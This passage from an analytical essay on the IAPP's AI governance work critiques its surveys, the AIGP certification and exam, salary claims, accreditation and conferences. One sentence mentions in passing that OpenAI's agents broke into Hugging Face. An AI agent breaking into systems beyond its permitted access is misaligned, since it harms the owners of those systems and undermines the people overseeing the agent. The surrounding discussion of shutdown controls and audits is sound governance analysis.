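The IAPP doesn't explain in the report how it found its respondents. For the following year's survey, Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde (2025), in *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*, sought responses from the IAPP's "global membership base". The 2024 survey probably drew on much the same people. People who join the IAPP and answer dozens of questions about governance are more likely than most to work for companies that take it seriously, so the 77% is probably too high for companies in general.

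The IAPP accepts part of this criticism. Casovan said in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias", but argued that privacy teams were clearly being drawn into AI work. That is fair, and even a biased sample can reveal a trend if the audience and question stay the same. Privacy functions ranked AI governance ninth among their strategic priorities in 2022 and second in 2023, and sampling bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large change in one year.

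The report's claims about cause and effect are weaker. The IAPP writes that organisations with an effective AI governance committee "see benefits" in the form of fewer difficulties. Of the 16 difficulties it tested, only five were significantly less common among respondents with a committee. Three of those five were an unclear mandate, a board that didn't understand AI, and a board that didn't understand AI governance. A board that already understands the subject may be more willing to set up a committee. Larger companies are also more likely to have mature programmes, whether or not they have a committee.

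The IAPP also concludes that privacy teams and ethics and compliance teams are "likely the better choice" to lead AI governance. Where privacy led, 67% of respondents were confident of complying with the AI Act, compared with 74% where ethics and compliance led and 36% where IT led. But respondents' confidence doesn't show that their organisations comply, and privacy professionals are not neutral judges of programmes that privacy teams run. Judging by the percentages in the tables, the 74% comes from only about 30 people.

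Another problem with the IT comparison is that organisations where IT led were less likely to use AI. Among respondents whose organisations didn't use AI, 46% said the Act didn't apply to them, so some of the low confidence in IT may come from people who had nothing to comply with.

Credo AI's part in the report is a reason for caution, because the company gains when readers decide they need a formal programme and software to run it. There is no sign that it altered the results, and one case study goes against its interest by describing how Boston Consulting Group compared the products on the market, found that none met its needs and built its own tool.

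The IAPP itself says that it is "not clear" whether AI use or a committee comes first, that its measures of maturity are subjective, that a small company may not need a committee, and that there is no single best way to organise the work. These caveats answer the criticisms well, but they are easy to miss when a headline or an infographic repeats one percentage.

### What the newer surveys add

The IAPP does not seem to have published a 2026 edition of the Profession Report, but it included AI governance in its 2026 Governance Survey. In *Digital governance in 2026*, LaLonde (2026) appealed for respondents by telling readers that the results would help guide policy and benchmark their teams. The prospect of guiding policy may attract people with strong views about regulation. The IAPP has so far released results mostly about digital risk in general, so its fullest figures on AI governance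 are more than two years old.

Two more recent-looking figures from AdExchanger both appear to be misreadings. It reported that 48% of companies lack the budget and resources to invest in governance professionals, and that 67% give privacy the main responsibility for AI governance.

The 48% matches an item in the IAPP's *Navigate* (2025), which ranks risks to the governance of all digital technology, not just AI. More than 600 professionals chose the most important risks, and 48% of them chose a lack of money for "governance professionals, practices and tooling". Respondents could choose this without their own company being short of money. The 67% is probably the confidence figure from the Profession Report, which applies only to the 22% of organisations where privacy leads.

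In the IAPP's *Navigate* (2026), only 20% of respondents chose the same budget item. This doesn't mean that budgets improved, because respondents could pick only three risks in 2026, whereas in 2025 they picked more than four on average from the top ten alone. Ranks are somewhat safer to compare. The budget item fell from fourth to sixth, while AI as something that makes other risks worse stayed second. But ranks can also mislead. Privacy and data protection risk came first in 2025 with 58% and was missing from the top ten a year later. It seems more likely that the list or the method changed than that concern collapsed.

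The fuller analysis, *Digital Risk Report 2026* (LaLonde and Jones, 2026), followed on 28 October and drew on a survey of nearly 600 people, interviews and companies' annual reports. LaLonde and Jones stress that 81% of respondents put at least one geopolitical risk in their top three, and 77% at least one organisational risk. These figures are less striking than they look, because if the report's four categories are about the same size, someone picking three risks at random would include a given category roughly 60% of the time.

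*RegTech Report 2026* (Jones, 2026) is based on a survey about compliance software, which more than 600 people in 50 countries and territories answered between February and April. Jones describes use of these tools as widespread and says a growing number of organisations are considering new suppliers. The free summary has no percentages to support either statement, and the full report is for members.

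An outside survey helps show what "working on AI governance" might mean. ISACA (2026), an association for people in IT audit, security and related fields, polled more than 3,400 professionals. Only 38% said their organisation had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% a year earlier. Another 30% had a limited policy and 25% had no active one. These results don't disprove the IAPP's 77%, which came from a different question two years earlier, since a company can work on AI governance for a long time before it has a complete policy.

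ISACA's jobs figure is also well below the IAPP's 98%. In its poll, 36% expected their organisation to add AI-related jobs in the next 12 months, a much wider category than governance jobs. In a separate survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals, ISACA (2026) found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year. If privacy teams are taking on AI governance work, some are doing so with fewer people.

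ISACA isn't neutral either, since it sells three AI credentials and surveys much the same kind of professional. But some of its questions were harder to answer with general optimism. Among respondents, 56% didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding one.

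## What do the AIGP certification and the conferences teach, and what are they worth?

The AIGP is the IAPP's certificate for people who oversee AI inside organisations. Candidates earn it by passing a multiple-choice exam on the risks of AI, the laws that apply to it and how to govern systems a company builds or buys. The IAPP also holds conferences on these subjects. It sells AIGP training alongside them, and attendance counts towards keeping the certificate.

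### How the syllabus developed

The first version of the AIGP syllabus, which the IAPP calls the Body of Knowledge, appeared in June 2023 and had six main parts, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Governance Professional Body of Knowledge Released by IAPP* (2023). Jacob (2024) reported in *IAPP Launches New AI Governance Professional Certification* that the exam launched in March 2024, and the first candidates sat it in April.

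Version 2 reorganised the material into four domains. The IAPP's *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025, version 2.0.1) explains that the change was meant to separate the governance of AI development more clearly from the governance of its use, and to focus on practical responsibilities instead of theoretical questions.

The current version, 2.1, keeps the four domains. The IAPP's exam development board approved it on 9 September 2025, and it took effect on 2 February 2026. The IAPP does not seem to have announced a version for 2027. It promises candidates at least 90 days' notice of new content, so a change in early February 2027 would have required an announcement by early November.

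### The four domains

The IAPP sets a minimum and maximum number of questions for each domain. The ranges and sample tasks below come from version 2.0.1, and the IAPP's list of changes for 2026 doesn't include any to the ranges.

| Domain | Questions | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| I. Foundations of AI governance | 16–20 | Define the roles and responsibilities of the people involved |
| II. Laws, standards and frameworks | 19–23 | Understand how intellectual property law limits the use of training data |
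| III. Governing AI development | 21–25 | Document where training data came from |
| IV. Governing AI deployment and use | 21–25 | Create controls for deactivating a model when necessary |

Domain I covers what AI is, how it can cause harm and which policies a company needs. Much of Domain II will be familiar to privacy staff, since it starts with consent, data minimisation and impact assessments. It then covers laws on discrimination, consumer protection and product liability, laws written for AI, and standards. The standards include the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation.

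Domain III covers a model's design, testing, release and maintenance. Domain IV covers the organisation that uses the model, which has to choose it, read the vendor's contract, monitor its performance and anticipate unintended uses.

Version 2.0.1 includes bias testing, security testing, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and the EU's rules for general-purpose models. It does not mention catastrophic risk by name. The nearest entry is "misalignment with objectives", one example in a list of risks. The exam therefore focuses, like most of the IAPP's news coverage, on organisations that use AI in ordinary business.

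### What changed in 2026

The main change is in the law section, where the part on AI-specific law covered only the EU AI Act in version 2.0.1. The IAPP left out individual US state laws because they were "piecemeal" and could overwhelm the rest of the exam, and referred candidates to its state tracker. According to the IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional* page, this part now also covers other AI laws that have passed.

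The IAPP also added the word "system" in many places where the syllabus had referred only to models. The change is substantive because a model is only the trained component, while a system also includes the software around it, its input data and the way people use the results. Two employers could use the same model to score job applicants and still treat them very differently, if one rejects everyone below a fixed score and the other has a recruiter read every application.

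Version 2.0.1 doesn't mention AI agents, but version 2.1 refers to agentic architectures, or ways of designing agents. The IAPP's list of changes doesn't mention this addition, so it is probably one of the examples that the IAPP says it added for clarity. Version 2.1 also drops ARIA, a NIST programme for evaluating AI.

### Taking the exam and keeping the certificate

The exam has 100 questions, of which 85 count towards the result. Candidates have two hours and 45 minutes plus a 15-minute break, so the IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) calls it a three-hour exam. There are no prerequisites, but the IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of study.

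According to the store page for the IAPP's *AIGP Exam*, the fee is $799, or $649 for members. Candidates must sit the exam within a year of paying, either at a test centre or at home under remote supervision. The certificate lasts two years. To renew it, holders need 20 credits of continuing education and must either pay $250 or hold an IAPP membership, which costs $295 a year. They don't have to retake the exam.

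The IAPP's pages conflict on two of these rules. According to the store, a non-member's exam fee includes the first maintenance fee, but according to the study guide, non-members must pay $250 for it. The 20 credits are required every year in the study guide, but over the whole two-year term in the store. Anyone budgeting for the certificate should ask the IAPP which version is right.

### What does a pass show?

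Passing the AIGP exam shows that someone knows the main concepts and duties and can apply them to a short written case. The IAPP says the exam questions mostly test whether candidates can remember, understand, apply and analyse the material.

The AIGP syllabus includes creating policies, delivering a training programme, and planning and performing tests on a model. A multiple-choice exam can check whether a candidate recognises a good policy, but it doesn't require the candidate to write one.

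The pass mark is also hard to interpret. The IAPP's *Certification FAQs* explain that it converts the number of correct answers to a scale from 100 to 500, on which 300 is a pass. A score of 300 does not mean that 60% of the answers were correct. The IAPP sets the threshold after trial testing, statistical analysis and a review by its exam board. It doesn't tell candidates how many questions they got right. There is also no minimum score for each domain, so a lawyer could do badly on AI development, make up the marks on the law and still pass.

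A scenario question of the type the exam uses might read:

*A hotel group uses a vendor's software to rank job applicants. After the vendor replaces the underlying model, the share of women on the group's shortlists falls from 48% to 31%. What should the group's AI governance lead do first?*

- A. Ask the vendor to retrain the model on the group's own hiring records.
- B. Suspend use of the rankings and investigate the change.
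- C. Add a notice telling applicants that software ranks them.
- D. Lower the score that women need to reach the shortlist.

The best answer is B. To choose it, a candidate has to know that the company using a system shares responsibility for it, that a new model needs a new assessment, and that limiting possible harm comes before repairs. A relies on an unconfirmed cause and might copy old biases into the new model. C may be a legal duty, but it does nothing about the rankings. D could itself be unlawful discrimination.

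The question leaves out most of the difficult work because it states the two percentages. In a real company, someone would first have to decide to monitor shortlists by sex and find a lawful way to do it. They would then have to work out whether chance, different vacancies or the new model caused the drop. They might also have to persuade a hiring manager to stop using the software in the busiest month of the year. Passing the exam is weak evidence that someone can do any of this.

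### Keeping up with a fast-changing field

Candidates taking the exam in December 2026 are studying a syllabus the IAPP approved almost 15 months ago. Since then the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, Illinois has passed a frontier AI law, and OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face.

The delay affects the exam questions more than the syllabus. The heading "Understand the key requirements for high-risk systems" still makes sense, but a question about when those requirements begin would have a different answer now than in 2025. Outsiders can't check whether the IAPP has corrected such questions, because it keeps them secret.

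The IAPP revises the AIGP regularly, though the schedule has slowed. When the first syllabus came out, Doug Forman, the IAPP's certification director, said the organization would review updates every six months. By 2025 the review was annual. Each year the IAPP typically updates about 10–15% of each version of the exam, according to its *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*.

There are good reasons to update the exam slowly, since candidates need a stable syllabus and the IAPP has to try out new questions before it can score them fairly. But slow updates make the certificate better evidence of a grounding in the subject than of current knowledge, especially for people who passed some time ago. Someone who passed in April 2024 and renewed two years later may never have answered a question on the 2026 material.

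The renewal credits are meant to fill this gap, but whether they do depends on what each holder chooses to read or attend. Houlihan's 768-word opinion piece on the Seattle conference, for example, is eligible for credit.

### Is the certificate worth having?

There is little direct evidence. The IAPP says more than 41,000 people hold at least one of its certifications, but it does not seem to publish a separate figure for the AIGP.

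The main evidence on pay comes from Kanthasamy and Jones, in *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*. More than 1,600 people in over 60 countries answered the survey behind it in March and April 2025. These were the median salaries:

| Field of work | Median salary |
|---|---|
| Privacy only | $123,000 |
| AI governance only | $151,800 |
| Privacy and AI governance | $169,700 |

These figures compare pay across jobs, not certificates, and the differences may also reflect seniority or country.

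Kanthasamy and Jones also report higher median pay among people with an IAPP certification, and higher still among those with several. At least 77% of respondents had one, so the group without one was fairly small. Experienced people have had more time to collect certifications, and employers that pay for exams may also pay better salaries. The report's public summary doesn't give a separate result for the AIGP.

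Kanthasamy and Jones accept that the results don't necessarily prove cause and effect, but still conclude that employees with more qualifications "tend to be more valuable to their organizations". On its *Certification* page, the IAPP tells readers that certification will "increase your earning potential", which is a stronger promise than the survey supports.

Job adverts would be better evidence of what employers want. The IAPP collected public job profiles in AI governance for its new skills framework, but does not seem to have published how many asked for the AIGP. The companies that committed to training their staff through the IAPP evidently saw some use in it, though many of them have other ties to the association.

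The AIGP also lacks the outside accreditation that four of the IAPP's privacy certificates have. The IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* page lists those four as recognised by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, a US body, under ISO 17024, the international standard for organisations that certify people. In its FAQs, the IAPP says more loosely that "IAPP's certifications" have this recognition, which could mislead an AIGP candidate.

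Accreditation lets an outsider check how the certifier runs its exam, though it doesn't prove the exam is useful. Accreditation also requires the certifier to keep training and exams apart. The IAPP says its trainers know the topics but cannot see the questions, which is an important safeguard because the IAPP sells both the training and the exam.

AI credentials can get this accreditation. TRECCERT, a rival certifier, says the same board has accredited its certificates for people who implement or audit ISO 42001. Maundrill (2026) reported in October, in *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*, that ISACA was also adding a competing credential focused on AI governance.

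The AIGP is probably most useful to a lawyer or privacy officer who is moving into AI work and needs an organised introduction, or proof that they have had one. An employer hiring someone to test models should ask for examples of that person's tests.

### The textbook and the skills framework

This autumn the IAPP began selling an official textbook for the AIGP, *AI Governance: From Strategy to Execution*. The 388-page book costs $95, or $85 for members. The IAPP names Kevin Fumai as lead author and lists chapters on regulation, model training, risk assessment, cybersecurity, and agents and emerging technologies. The book appears to give agents more prominence than the exam does, which makes it useful beyond test preparation.

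The IAPP says that no paid resource is necessary to pass the AIGP exam, and that nothing outside the free Body of Knowledge will appear on it. The official online course is therefore optional, and at $1,195 it costs more than the exam.

Of the 45 chapter authors, only 14 have "AIGP" after their names, and Casovan isn't one of them. The IAPP evidently doesn't consider the certificate necessary for expertise in the subject.

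The *AI Governance Skills Framework*, which the IAPP published for members on 30 September, describes the jobs people do in this field. In it, Casovan explains that the IAPP drew on its surveys, outside research and job profiles from January to July 2026. The IAPP sorted the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance.

The first part of the framework, on executive functions, identifies the leaders accountable for AI governance. The second sets out professional profiles for the people who do the work, with their tasks, skills and knowledge. The format comes from a similar framework for cybersecurity jobs by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

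The framework is separate from the exam. Casovan hopes later versions will connect the profiles to an outside standard or to education, but says the job market has to mature first. For now, employers can use the framework to see what the AIGP leaves out. The same certificate covers people in all eight types of work, although a lawyer who interprets the AI Act and an engineer who tests models need very different skills. The IAPP itself calls AI governance a "team sport", which is a good reason not to expect one certified person to do everything.

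### From AI conferences to joint conferences

The IAPP held its first AI Governance Global conference in Boston in November 2023, as it had promised when it opened the AI center. A European series followed. EDPO, a company that attended the 2025 event, reported in *IAPP Dublin AI Governance Global 2025* that speakers treated AI as a matter for the whole organisation and expected the EU AI Act to have a significant impact.

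The Dublin conference returned in June 2026. The IAPP says it drew hundreds of AI governance professionals and that the speakers included Lucilla Sioli, director of the EU's AI Office, and Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament.

The IAPP is merging its AI events with its privacy conferences. The October conference in Seattle was called "Privacy. Security. Risk. + AI Governance". The Brussels conference, called the Europe Data Protection Congress in 2025, became the Europe Congress in 2026, and the IAPP advertised it as covering privacy, AI governance and cybersecurity law. Dublin still had a separate AI event this year, but Mommaerts (2026), in *IAPP UK Intensive 2026 in London*, reported that it would join the London privacy conference in 2027.

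Combining AI with data protection suits people who handle both subjects, and it fits the IAPP's wider mission. It may also leave less room for AI sessions. The Brussels congress in November took place alongside the Global Privacy Assembly, an international forum of privacy regulators. The IAPP's *Speakers* page featured the assembly's chair, Philippe Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner.

The IAPP's keynote speakers also included the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who has written a book on how powerful people use predictions to dominate others, and Ray Eitel-Porter, a specialist in responsible AI. Roccia reported recurring practical concern about the wave of requests for personal data that people now make using AI, which burdens companies and regulators.

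### From principles to audits

The conference programmes increasingly focus on proving that governance works. At the 2025 Brussels congress, the IAPP's *Practical AI Governance* session, which had an official from the EU's AI Office on the panel, covered the shift from voluntary principles to enforceable laws and standards. By 2026, several sessions were about audits and assurance.

The IAPP's Dublin workshop *AI System Audits and Assurance* covered model validation, data governance and documentation. Another session there, *Audit-Ready AI* by Bowman, van der Zwan and César, focused on auditing a company's AI governance programme, including the audit's timeline, scope and required documents.

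A programme audit and a model test check different things. Suppose the hotel group's policy requires a recruiter to review every ranking. An auditor might ask for records of how often recruiters overruled the software, and without them the group can't show that the reviews took place. But even perfect records wouldn't show that the rankings were fair, so someone would still have to test the model.

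In November, the IAPP panel *Making AI Governance Auditable and Accountable Through BCRs and ISO Frameworks* took up the same problem in Brussels. Binding corporate rules (BCRs) are data protection rules that a multinational adopts for transfers of personal data within its group. The panel discussed using such familiar methods to produce evidence of compliance with AI Act duties, including risk management and human oversight.

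European standards should eventually make this evidence more uniform. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and maintaining their products. EN 18286 is the standard for that duty. Eventbrite's *EN 18286 Quality Management Systems Fundamentals Course* advertises a one-day introduction for beginners, so training companies already see a market for teaching the standard. Version 2.0.1 of the AIGP syllabus includes quality management among the Act's requirements but doesn't name EN 18286, so a certificate holder who works for a provider would have to learn the standard separately.

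Agents create a further problem for auditors because they take actions as well as give answers. The IAPP's *From Assistants to Agents* describes a beginner-level workshop in Brussels meant to turn regulators' expectations into practical safeguards. Houlihan took a useful minimum standard from Seattle: a company should define what an agent may do, monitor its actions and make sure someone has both the authority and the ability to stop it. Houlihan also warned that a purchasing review may reveal little if the supplier adds an AI feature afterwards.
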